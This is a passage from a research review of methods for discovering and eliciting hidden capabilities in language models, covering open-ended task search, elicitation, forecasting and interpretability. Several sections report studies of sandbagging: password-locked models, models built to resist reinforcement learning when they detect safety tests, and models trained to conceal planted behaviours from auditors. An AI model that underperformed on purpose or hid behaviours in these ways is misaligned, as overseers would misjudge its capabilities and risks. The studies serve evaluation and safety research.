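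*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) extends ACD by evolving a population of models along with the tasks. The scientist model writes a harder, easier or different version of a task depending on how many models pass it. Each model gets a "skill vector", a row of ones and zeros showing which tasks it solved. Selection favours models that solve tasks that better models don't.

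Dai and colleagues aim to breed useful small models, but a developer could use the same vectors to compare a new model with its predecessor. Any task whose entry changes from zero to one points to a possible new capability. Dai and colleagues remove tasks that no model can solve, which makes sense for their purpose because many of those tasks may be broken. A developer looking for new capabilities should keep the unsolved tasks that work properly, since the next model may solve them.

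Using several different models as scientists probably helps too. In *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026), language models wrote programs that fight each other in a computer game called Core War. With the same budget, a mix of four models found a better and more varied set of programs than copies of a single model. This evidence comes from one game, but it fits the result of changing the scientist in ACD.

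Many of the newer tools look for failures. *ProbeLLM* (2026) divides its effort between exploring new topics and following up failures it has already found. *ProbeAgent* (2026) applies a similar approach to agents. It collected 1,244 explained failures across 22 combinations of model and software, and it checks explanations by turning them into new tests. A developer could instead reward such tools for finding unexpected successes. These would be harder to check than failures on easy tasks, because it may take an expert to confirm that a model has succeeded at a hard task.

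Revising early attempts seems to matter a great deal. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) searched for harmful actions by agents that operate a computer, starting from harmless instructions. Between 69% and 86% of the successful cases appeared only after the search software revised the instruction in response to what the agent did, so a fixed list of initial instructions would have missed most of them.

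### A worked example

Suppose a developer has just trained a general-purpose language model and has a month to screen it before release. The developer picks 20 domains, including mathematics, music, games, invented languages and identifying people or places from text. Three scientist models from different companies each propose 100 task families per domain, or 6,000 in total. If a third are new and valid, 2,000 remain.

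A separate team runs the fixed set of hazard tests, which covers categories such as computer security, biology, chemistry and manipulation. If the open-ended search finds something in one of these categories, that team takes over before anyone generates more examples.

Before testing, staff who know the training data estimate the chance that the model will pass each task, which takes about 33 hours at a minute per task. The estimates need to come first because people who have seen an answer find it hard to say what they would have expected. A hit is a surprising success, defined as a success on a task to which staff gave less than a 10% chance.

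*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an automatic alternative, in which a model rates how unexpected each behaviour is from 1 to 5. With only a written rubric, the model made dull and repetitive choices, so the researchers also showed it five examples each time, drawn from a pool of 185. Their method ignores behaviours that occur less than 30% of the time, and a capability search would need a much lower cut-off.

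The developer tests at four levels of effort:

1. All 2,000 tasks get a plain prompt and five attempts. The previous model and the controls take the same tests.
2. The 1,000 tasks that staff thought the model would fail get 60 attempts each, spread over three prompt formats, some with worked examples.
3. One hundred of the remaining failures get tools and long runs. Staff choose half of these for their importance and half at random, because the random half gives some idea of what the cheaper levels missed.
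4. For ten kinds of task, the developer trains a copy of the model on a few dozen examples.

The level at which a capability appears also suggests who could find it, since far more people can try a plain prompt than can train the model further.

#### A noisy assay

In one domain, the model has to work out the grammar of an invented language from sample sentences, and an AI judge scores its explanation from 0 to 100. The positive control, a model trained on such puzzles, averages 70 with a standard deviation of 12. The negative control, a small, old model, averages 40 with a standard deviation of 8, because the judge gives some credit for fluent nonsense. The separation between the controls is poor:

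Z′ = 1 − 3(12 + 8)/|70 − 40| = 1 − 60/30 = −1

Almost all of the negative control's scores should lie between 16 and 64, and the positive control's range starts at 34, so a single score of 50 could easily come from either. The assay may still be good enough for a first pass. A cut-off at 52 is 1.5 standard deviations from each control's average, so if the scores follow a bell curve, one run would misclassify each control about 7% of the time. The assay would often miss an ability weaker than the positive control's.

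Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise. With 16 runs, the standard deviations fall by a factor of four, to 3 and 2, and Z′ rises to 0.5. This works only if the errors are independent, so the developer should vary the wording of the prompt between runs.

A better scoring rule may save more effort. Suppose the model has to translate new sentences, which a program can check, and this lowers the negative control's average to 10 while the other figures stay the same. Z′ for a single run rises to 0, and four runs are enough to reach 0.5.

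#### Confirming the hits

Suppose the model can do 40 of the 1,000 tasks that staff thought unlikely, and the automatic judge correctly passes all 40. If the judge also wrongly passes 5% of the other 960, it adds 48 false hits, and fewer than half of the 88 hits are real. For each hit, a different scientist model writes new tasks of the same kind, and a different judge scores them. If this judge also wrongly passes 5%, and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, only two or three false hits remain. In practice, two AI judges may well pass the same kind of fluent but wrong answer.

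Several other checks take little effort. The developer can search the training data for the task and its answer, which would have found the zebra puzzle. If the negative control passes too, the task was easier than staff thought. Removing the examples and tools one at a time shows what the success depends on. Finally, an expert reads the full record of each hit that passes these checks, including the original instructions.

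If staff's estimates for the 1,000 tasks averaged 4%, they should have expected 40 real successes overall, even though each one was individually surprising. A total of 40 would therefore not necessarily mean that they had misjudged the model, but 150 would suggest that it was much more capable than they had thought.

The costs below are rough assumptions. The assumed price of a proposal is close to what Lu and colleagues paid with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist. A model that reasons for longer could cost many times more to test.

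| Stage | Number | Cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing and filtering tasks | 6,000 | $0.15 | $900 |
| Staff estimates | 2,000 | $1.50 | $3,000 |
| Level 1, on four models | 2,000 | $0.40 | $800 |
| Level 2 | 1,000 | $2 | $2,000 |
| Level 3 | 100 | $50 | $5,000 |
| Level 4 | 10 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Automatic retests of hits | 100 | $10 | $1,000 |
| Two hours of expert checking per surviving hit | 50 | $300 | $15,000 |
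| **Total** | | | **$32,700** |

Labor makes up more than half of the total cost, so better automatic checks would save more than cheaper computing. The total excludes the hazard battery, and the developer would have to repeat at least the cheaper stages for each major update.

The developer should also test the whole search on an older model with a capability that people discovered late, such as GPT-4o with its skill at chess. None of the 25 clusters that ACD found in GPT-4o mentions chess in its name, although a broader cluster could contain a few chess tasks. For a fair test, the scientist models would need to have finished training before the discovery became public. Otherwise they might propose chess games because the discovery was in their training data.

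## When a model fails a test, does it lack the ability?

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester didn't put in enough effort to bring the ability out, and a low score alone does not show which. The second case is a false negative, like a drug that looks inert because it was tested at too low a dose. GPT-4o, for example, played chess badly in ordinary conversation but played well after two changes to the prompt.

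### Why a capable model may fail

Sometimes a model fails a test because of how the task is worded. Kelly and colleagues wrote four closely matched versions of every task in their exam. On one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version. The models failed that version in 78 of 108 attempts, but failed the other three versions in only 11 of 324. Anyone who had tested only the hard version would have concluded that most of these models could not do such puzzles.

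A model can also fail a test because it lacks tools. A programmer who cannot run code makes mistakes that a quick trial would catch, and so does a model. Testers should supply any tool that a likely user would have, though better tools may appear after release.

On hard tasks, models often run out of computing time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much more than published tests usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points to the average score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. On a medical test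 and one of the two programming tests, the higher limit added just 0.3 points.

How a model's score changes as the token limit rises is a better guide to its ability than any single score. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 computer security exercises, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their final scores are lower bounds. Even a score that has stopped rising may not show a model's full ability, because it might start rising again with a different set-up. The study also found that newer models usually made better use of large budgets. A developer who keeps the same limit from year to year may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

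Refusals also hide abilities, even on harmless questions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its attempts at Kelly and colleagues' exam, which lowered its score on their strictest measure of reliability by about four points. Refusals are presumably much more common on dangerous subjects. Developers can avoid them by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists prompting such a version as one of two common elicitation methods. The other is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on examples of the task.

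Companies differ in how much of this work they report. A table from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compares eight companies' tests of their 2025 models with the European Union's code of practice, which calls for state-of-the-art elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described at least some elicitation methods, while the table records none for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

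Finally, a model could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. A malicious developer could train a model to do badly on safety tests, or a future model could hide a dangerous ability of its own accord. A developer could also cause it by accident, by trying to make a model forget dangerous knowledge but only teaching it to answer badly.

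### How many attempts are enough?

If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a *p* = 0.01 chance of succeeding on each of *k* = 100 independent attempts, the chance that it fails every time is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 63%.

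| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a model fails all *k* attempts, a tester can use the same formula to conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below roughly 3/*k*. After 100 failed attempts, that limit is about 3%.

Attempts with the same prompt are often far from independent. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time with one wording in 20 and never with the others, so its average success rate is 1%. A tester who tries 100 different wordings once each has about a 63% chance of a success, as before. But a tester who picks one wording and repeats it 100 times has only about a 5% chance, because 19 out of 20 wordings never work.

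In Kelly and colleagues' exam, the model with the best score, GPT-6.2 Astra, was correct on 97.8% of single attempts. Allowing four attempts at each prompt raised this only to 97.9%, because its few failures were mostly on prompts that it got wrong every time. Yet it solved at least one version of every task, so rewording a question helped even when repeating it did not.

When a model makes many attempts, some successes will be lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice question with four options, someone guessing at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) took 1,024 answers per question from a model on a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Before extra training, the model got one question right three times and another once. Afterwards, it never got either right. Random guessing would produce about one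 correct answer in 1,024, so the earlier successes are weak evidence that the model could ever solve either question.

For this reason, *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) recommends checking the reasoning behind a sample of the successes. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if it solved the task in at least two of five runs. Qu also notes that no finite number of attempts can distinguish a success rate of zero from a very small one. A tester can only ask whether success is likely enough to occur within a feasible number of attempts.

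### Hiding an ability on purpose

Elicitation methods are hard to compare on ordinary models, because nobody knows how much ability remains to be found. Researchers have therefore built models with a known ability that ordinary prompts do not bring out. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password showed what the model could do, and the researchers measured how much of that performance each method recovered without it.

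Fine-tuning on good examples worked very well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information.

Training on examples was less effective when they came from a weaker model that often made mistakes. Adding more of these examples did not make it as effective as training on good ones. Reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, worked only if the locked model already succeeded occasionally. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a model so weak that it solved almost nothing, so there were few correct answers to reward. These limits could matter for a model that exceeds human experts, since nobody could write good examples for it.

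These results probably make elicitation look easier than it is. The models were small by today's standards, and the researchers added most of the locks with a little training at the end. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples. An ability that nobody deliberately trained and then hid may also be harder to elicit.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods on locked models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities in that study, though only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering, which shifts a model's internal numbers in a chosen direction, failed.

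Le and colleagues got much better results by setting those internal numbers to the values they have when the model performs honestly. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven locked models. On three models released with *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It failed on models with a different safeguard, which disrupts their internal processing again at every step. The researchers also used the password to see what honest performance looked like, and a real tester would not have it.

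### Testers who do not know the answer

In those experiments the researchers knew that each model was hiding something. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, studied what happens when the testers don't know. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test. A blue team had to work out which two, and could compare all five with a weaker model that it knew to be honest.

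The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internal activity, but judged only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models of sandbagging, and the only model it confidently judged fit for release was in fact sandbagging. That model had learned to imitate a weaker one so well that its mistakes looked genuine. Prompting was also misleading, because some prompts improved honest models more than sandbagging ones.

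One of the honest models was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked large. The blue team expected more of it and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. The rules rewarded confident answers, so this figure is probably inflated. Still, a tester determined not to miss a hidden ability can easily see one in a model that is just weak.

The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct solution restored the full performance of the sandbagging model the team had missed. The team ran out of time to try this on the other sandbagging model's weak test, where a later check showed it would have worked. The team finished with two of five correct. Training on other kinds of task, or training the model not to refuse, helped much less. The exercise cannot give reliable error rates because it involved one blue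 team and ten models across the practice and main games.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect. This is fairly good news for a developer worried about hazards, who mainly needs to know what the model can do. Fine-tuning on the task helps to show this whether or not the model was holding back.

If the developer has no correct solutions to train the model on, the remaining option is reinforcement learning. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that resist it. One of them normally passed about 65% of test cases on programming tasks, but only about 20% when it recognised signs of a safety test. Reinforcement learning barely improved the strongly locked version, while a weakly locked version reached two to three times its starting score. Reinforcement learning strengthens the attempts that earn more reward than the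 rest, so it has little effect on a model that avoids good attempts altogether. In a similar experiment with biosecurity questions, the same training improved an unlocked model, which shows that the procedure itself worked.

Fine-tuning reversed even the strong lock in about 100 training steps when the researchers used a smaller model's solutions and kept only the correct ones. Greenblatt and colleagues' disappointing results with a weaker model may therefore have been partly due to mistakes in its examples. The approach still needs a weaker model that sometimes succeeds and a way to recognise its correct solutions.

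Jang and colleagues trained their models to resist this kind of elicitation, so their experiments show that a model could resist it but are not evidence that released models do. They also found that current models sometimes reason about holding back if they know enough about their training, but seldom act on that reasoning.

### Did training reveal the ability or teach it?

A model that passes a test after fine-tuning may have learned the skill from the fine-tuning. This clearly happened in Taylor and colleagues' study. After training on one recorded game of tic-tac-toe, most of the models won or drew nearly every time, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the recorded moves. On the security exercises, the password raised one sandbagging model's score by 13 points, while training on one example raised it by about 35, so more than half of the gain from training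 came from something other than removing the password lock.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why a latent ability is hard to distinguish from a missing one. A model with a latent ability and a model without it can get identical scores before training, but the model without it has more to learn.

They measure the amount learned in bits:

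EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

Here ℓ₁ measures, in bits, how improbable the model rated the first correct answer just before training on it, ℓ₂ does the same for the second, and so on. *L* is the trained model's average on new questions. Suppose the ℓ values for 100 answers add up to 60 bits, and *L* is 0.4 bits per answer. The model has absorbed 60 − (100 × 0.4) = 20 bits of useful information, less than it takes to store three letters of text. If its score has jumped from 10% to 80%, most of the ability was probably there before training. Some of the early gain may come from learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues suggest scoring only the answer itself.

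Experiments suggest that very little learning can be enough to unlock an ability. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example often unlock much of a model's maximum performance when the ability is already present. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of a performance gap. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold about as much information as 200 letters.

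Using few examples is therefore a good control, but the tic-tac-toe result shows that even one example can teach the model if it contains the answer. Testers can also train the model on unrelated examples. Greenblatt and colleagues found that examples from one subject usually restored hidden performance in others, which the training is unlikely to have taught. If unrelated examples don't help, however, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. In the auditing game, unrelated examples worked on the model that sandbagged broadly but not on the one that sandbagged selectively.

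Another control is to give a weaker model the same training. Suppose 20 examples raise a large model's score on a chemistry test from 30% to 75%, and a small model's from 25% to 32%. The examples themselves seem to add about 7 points, so most of the large model's 45-point gain probably came from ability it already had. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a stronger model may also learn more from the same examples, but it gives the tester some idea of what gain to expect from an honest model. In the auditing game, the honest reference model gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks after training on one example.

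Longer training can teach a model new abilities. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model failed every puzzle in a family, with 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning. With 100 test puzzles, the model failed 12,800 times before that training, which puts its original success rate below about 0.02%. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that did better with two attempts after training than its base model did with sixteen. However, Qu cites work by Yue and colleagues in which models without the additional training caught up with trained ones when both had enough attempts.

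Qu thinks both can be right, depending on what the model could do before training. If it sometimes solves the whole task, training makes it succeed more often. If it can do every step but never combines them, training may teach it to combine them. If it can't do some of the steps, it has to learn those too. In Qu's experiments, some small models that had mastered every step did not improve under reinforcement learning until they had seen a few complete solutions.

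Training can also hide abilities. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a model trained on mathematics and code solved 12 programming problems that its base model had not, but failed on 22 that the base model had solved. A developer should therefore test both versions and count a problem as solved if either one solves it.

When assessing hazards, evaluators may not need to settle whether training revealed an ability or taught it. If the ability appears after training on ten examples, almost anyone who can fine-tune the model can obtain it.

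### Occasional and reliable success

A tester who has found an ability still needs to know how often the model can use it. Kelly and colleagues made six attempts at each prompt and estimated two things from them: the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, and the chance that all four do. If *c* of the six attempts were correct, the second is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. A model with five correct answers out of six is certain to have at least one success among any four of them. The chance that all four are correct is only 5/15, or 33%.

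Across the four versions of a task, a model can be very likely to succeed at least once but unlikely to succeed every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, had a 98.8% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts but only an 18.6% chance of 16 successes. More reasoning mostly improves reliability. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 right 35.3% of the time at low effort and 67.6% at maximum effort, while its chance of at least one success was over 99% at both levels. A low average score on these tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the ability. However, the researchers chose tasks that some model had already failed, so the gap between occasional and consistent success may be smaller in everyday use.

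Occasional success is usually the more important measure for hazards. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that early warning depends on the best a system can do, because abilities that appear only under favourable conditions today may soon become widespread. Someone looking for a software flaw at $2 an attempt, with a 1% success rate, would pay about $200 per success on average.

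If each attempt instead took a month of laboratory work to check, one success would take more than eight years of work on average at the same 1% success rate. McFadyen and colleagues' results show how much it helps to know which answers are right. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without it. Even the 9.3-point gain overstates the benefit to a user who lacks the expertise to pick out the right answer, because it counts a correct answer anywhere in the list.

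Reliability matters more when one mistake can ruin an attempt, such as when an intruder sets off an alarm partway through a long attack. A developer should therefore report both the chance that at least one attempt succeeds and the chance that they all do, along with the number of attempts and the effort needed to check each one.

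## Can capabilities be predicted, or read from inside the model?

Bringing out a single ability can take hundreds of attempts or a training run, so a developer can do this for only a small share of possible tasks. Two kinds of research might help developers choose those tasks. Forecasters estimate how well a model will do on a task before anyone tests the model on it. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to work out what it has learned.

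### Forecasting from scaling curves

Many forecasts start with a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls in a regular way as developers use larger models and more data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the most common formula for this:

L = E + A/*p*^*a* + B/*d*^*b*

Here *p* is the number of parameters and *d* is the amount of training text. Researchers find the other values by fitting the curve to small models. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became. If *a* is 0.3, making the model ten times larger halves the second term.

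Lourie and colleagues fitted the curve to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they could not see the curve. They needed 256 to estimate it accurately, and small errors still grew as they extrapolated further.

Predicting a model's score on a particular task from its loss is less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that scores closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows the amount of training computation directly. Popular benchmarks may be easier to forecast than most tasks.

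More flexible methods predict more accurately. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later scores on a task from its earlier scores and its loss on individual tokens. The average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. The method also worked on kinds of task not in its training data, but it still needs the model's earlier scores, so somebody must already have written the task and tested the model on it.

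Performance on related tasks can also help predict a capability. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) condensed many models' benchmark scores into a few general measures and used these to predict other scores. Programming ability, for example, was important for predicting how well models perform as agents. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues used a model's release date to predict its rating in comparisons judged by people, and then used that rating to predict its scores on agent benchmarks.

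These methods need data that a developer may not have. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that most forecasts require either a family of models of different sizes or meaningful scores from many models. Neither is available for a single training run with a new design.

### The dispute over sudden emergence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They concluded that such abilities cannot be predicted just by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models.

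Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how the models were scored. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts their argument that all-or-nothing scores make progress look abrupt, while continuous scores show smooth and predictable improvement.

Suppose each answer has ten digits, and a model gets each digit right independently with probability *p*. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*^10.

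| Model | Accuracy per digit | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 10.7% |
| E | 90% | 34.9% |

Accuracy per digit rises by ten percentage points from each model to the next. But on a test of 100 questions, model A would probably get none right, model C about three, and model E about 35. Someone who had seen only the whole-answer scores of the first three models would have had little reason to expect model E's score.

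The way a test is scored does not explain every jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice tests with continuous measures, such as the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Performance still improved only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. But *Observational Scaling Laws* found that performance rose smoothly, though steeply, on four tasks that Wei, Tay and colleagues had labelled emergent when it included more models. It could often forecast the rise from models that scored only slightly above chance.

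*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of sharp change but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures within a single training run.

Chance also affects when a model learns an ability, and whether it does at all. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each with different random starting values. The models learned to continue a repeated sequence at very different times. Some of the smaller ones never did, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded. A forecast based on size can therefore estimate how likely a model is to have an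 ability, but two models of the same size may still differ.

A continuous score can sometimes give early warning of a capability. In Billa's *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), the probability of the correct answer reached its halfway point 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%. Accuracy was typically still between 0 and 15% when the probability reached that point.

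*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) used another warning sign. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability to do it appear in weaker models than usual, and the effect grows with the amount of fine-tuning data. By measuring this effect in small models, the researchers could predict when the ability would appear without fine-tuning in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

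### Tasks that no model has tried

An open-ended search for capabilities requires forecasts of how models will perform on new tasks. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) had language models predict the benchmark scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from written descriptions alone. They compare this to virtual screening, in which drug researchers use software to choose which compounds to test. On results from 2025, GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 14.8 points out of 100, compared with 23.0 for guessing the average score every time. Its error was only slightly larger for newly introduced datasets (15.1 points) than for established ones (14.7).

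Forecasts with an error of 15 points are too inaccurate to show whether a model can do a task. But GPT-5 was clearly better than chance at predicting which of two parts of a benchmark would be harder, especially when the difference was large. A developer could use these comparisons to decide what to test first.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, a system that predicts whether a model will succeed on an individual question. ADeLe rates each question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. It then estimates a model's ability on each scale as the level at which the model succeeds half the time. If a question requires level 4 in logical reasoning and the model's ability is only 2, the model will probably fail, however good it is at everything else.

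The researchers tested 15 models on 16,108 questions. They trained a classifier on the ratings and measured how often it gave a randomly chosen success a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored about 84% on familiar kinds of task, 81% on tasks left out of its training, and 75% when whole benchmarks were left out. So it has some ability to predict success on unfamiliar tasks, though less for the reasoning models, for which its score fell the most on the left-out benchmarks.

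ADeLe would probably still miss some latent capabilities. It would rate chess played in conversation and chess written as a game record much the same, even if a model could play well in only one of those formats.

Forecasts generally predict typical results better than unusual ones. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) predicted how models would do on mathematics problems in a language left out of the analysis, to within 3.2 percentage points for each language's average difficulty and about 6 for individual models' scores. But Apertus-70B scored 23% in English, when the prediction based on its size and the language's features was 75%. The language features explained 92% of the differences between languages but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages. An unexpectedly high score would probably be just as hard to predict.

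A wrong forecast can still be useful to a developer, because it shows that a result is surprising. In a month-long screen, a forecasting model could replace the staff's estimates at much lower cost. Researchers could then follow up the tasks where the new model most exceeded the forecasts.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to particular patterns, called features, in these numbers. If a new model has features that its predecessor lacks, those features may point to something the new model has learned.

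One tool for finding such features is a crosscoder. Researchers run the same text through both models and record the activations. They then train a dictionary of features, with a pattern for each model, so that a small number of features at a time can approximately rebuild both sets of activations. To see whether a feature belongs mainly to model A, they can calculate

R = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* and *b* measure how strongly the feature contributes to rebuilding each model's activations. If *a* is 4 and *b* is 1, R is 0.8. A value of 0.5 means that the models share the feature equally, and a value near 1 means that it belongs almost entirely to model A. To learn what a feature does, researchers look at the text that activates it, then strengthen or weaken it and see how the model's output changes.

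Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used this method on models with different designs. They reserved part of the dictionary for features specific to each model, because ordinary crosscoders favour shared features. Comparing Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, they found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text.

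The search was open-ended, since nobody had specified these features in advance. But it found tendencies rather than capabilities, and a few questions about Chinese politics would probably have revealed the first one. In tests on artificial data, the method found more of the true differences than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually raised more false alarms. Of the 131,072 features in the Llama and Qwen dictionary, 5% were reserved for features found in only one model, which leaves more than 6,000 candidates to check.

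Comparing a model with a fine-tuned version of itself is easier. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reliably found the features responsible for planted changes, such as false facts, in ten small test models. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) looked for side effects of fine-tuning by running about 200 million tokens of unrelated text through the original and fine-tuned models, so the researchers did not need to guess which tasks had changed.

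The method probably works better on these test cases than it would on a major new model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on one narrow subject leaves obvious traces in the model's activations, but a new general-purpose model may differ from its predecessor in thousands of ways at once.

### Probes for stored knowledge

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one kind of information from a model's activations. For example, they can run questions with right and wrong answers through the model and train the probe to tell which answers are right. If the probe works on new questions, the activations contain information about the right answer, even if the model usually gives a wrong one.

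*Inside-Out* (2025) used probes to measure factual knowledge in three language models. On average, the probes found 40% more knowledge than methods that relied on the models' outputs. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Those failures alone would suggest that the model's success rate on such a question was below about 0.3%.

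Even with a better prompt, the model might not have been able to answer those questions, because the researchers supplied the right answer for the probe to rank, and recognising an answer is often easier than producing it. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), which tested models of six sizes at eight points in training, also found that information becomes readable inside a model before it affects the output.

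Probes are also a form of targeted evaluation, since someone has to choose a subject and collect questions with known answers. Within that subject, a probe can help a tester decide whether to put more effort into a test the model failed.

### Finding something planted

The planted behaviours in *AuditBench* also allow a comparison between inspection and ordinary questioning. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to admit it. A run counted as a success if any of the investigating model's ten final guesses was right.

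| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus varied prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus varied openings for the model's own reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best methods use only inputs and outputs, and a second AI model writes varied prompts for them. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on similar models that had learned from example conversations. Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but did not help the investigator, which often ignored them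 or could not separate the evidence from noise.

Two other studies looked for planted secrets and behaviours. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to keep secrets, such as the hidden word in a guessing game. Reading the activations worked better than ordinary questioning, but less well than the best prompting tricks. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without processing the secret, so the activations contain no trace of it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven *AuditBench* models it tried, but only after excluding six others that did not show their planted behaviour clearly enough.

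Most of this evidence is about models' tendencies and secrets. Taylor and colleagues ran an auditing game that did involve hidden abilities, and the testers misjudged most of the models.

### Early signs during training

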